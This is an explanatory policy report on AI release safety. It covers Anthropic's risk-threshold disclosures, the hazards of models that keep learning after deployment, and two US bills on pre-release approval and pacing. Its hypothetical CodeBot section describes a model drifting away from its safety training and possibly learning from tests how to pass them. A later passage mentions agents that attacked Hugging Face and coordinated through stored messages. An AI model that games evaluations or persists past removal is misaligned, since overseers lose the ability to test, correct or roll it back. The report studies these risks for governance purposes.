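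In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that it was getting harder to be confident. On 10 November the company disclosed in a filing to investors that it had met the current threshold. A day before the filing, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold by itself, and that this judgement was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based the decision it disclosed on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress.

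If waiting for proof might take a developer past the point of no return, it should base its decisions on the models it expects to have. Among the three frameworks, Anthropic's gives the earliest warning of this danger. But the warning obliges Anthropic to stop only if it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful.

### Systems that keep learning

Testing and rollback both rely on a model staying the same after release. Today's developers generally train a model, fix its weights, test it and then release it, so users get what the testers examined. A system that learns continually would keep changing its weights as people used it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate how this could go wrong.

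CodeBot passes its tests, is released, and keeps updating its weights as people use it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it gradually gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have honest reasons, so it learns to refuse less. Its safety training is stored in the same weights, and nothing protects that training from the updates. After six months, the original test results no longer describe CodeBot, even though nobody attacked it or decided to change it.

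If CodeBot updates itself every hour and each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a safeguard, there is about a 35 percent chance that at least one safeguard will break within six months. Constant testing might not help, because CodeBot could learn from the tests how to pass them.

Rollback also gets harder when a model keeps learning in its weights after release. A developer can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, but has no reliable way to remove one harmful habit from the model's weights. It could restore an old copy of the weights if it knew when the trouble began. If a fault appeared in the second month and somebody noticed it in the sixth, the developer would have to return to the copy from the first month, and users would lose everything useful that CodeBot had learned since. If each customer's copy had learned different things, the developer would have no single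 version to restore.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several safeguards for systems that keep learning after release. A regulator could require new tests whenever a system drifts too far from the version that passed, or require a log of what it has learned. Designers could keep the parts that learn separate from the parts that make the system safe. Researchers might eventually monitor the internal mechanisms behind a refusal, instead of trying thousands of requests to see whether the system still refuses. None of these safeguards is ready, but in January 2026 the Initiative thought continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for frontier models, which leaves some time to develop them.

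Part of the problem already exists, because a system can change its behaviour without changing its weights. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another through stored messages, and erasing the messages stopped them only briefly.

### Two proposals in Congress

In June the US government had to use export controls, which were designed for another purpose, to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic protested, but it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process. By early December, members of Congress had proposed several versions of such a process, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none of them is law.

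Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The check would therefore come before a model's weights are published and can no longer be recalled. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as Brundage thinks it should. Requiring approval would delay releases, including those of models that turn out to be harmless. The regulator would also have to rely on tests and small trials, which can miss faults that appear only in wide use. It could reduce both problems by approving a release in stages, starting with trusted users. A check on release would still come too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company.

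The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, the kind of penalty that does not cancel out in Tan's model. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would address the problem that repair times revealed by restricting how much more capable models could become while people were still fixing the last fault. However, most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, enough time for six releases at one every 12 weeks.

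In a roadmap published on 19 October, Anthropic wrote that policies against dangerous releases may also need to cover the pace of development, and it plans to produce a framework for this (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). In November its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on choices such as whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

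A legal limit on growth would need a measure of growth that companies could not easily dispute. Anthropic revised its own definition of a dangerous acceleration in April and again in July, and admitted that the definition had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research dramatically while other factors slow it down by the same amount. Progress would then look steady but could accelerate suddenly if the other factors went away.
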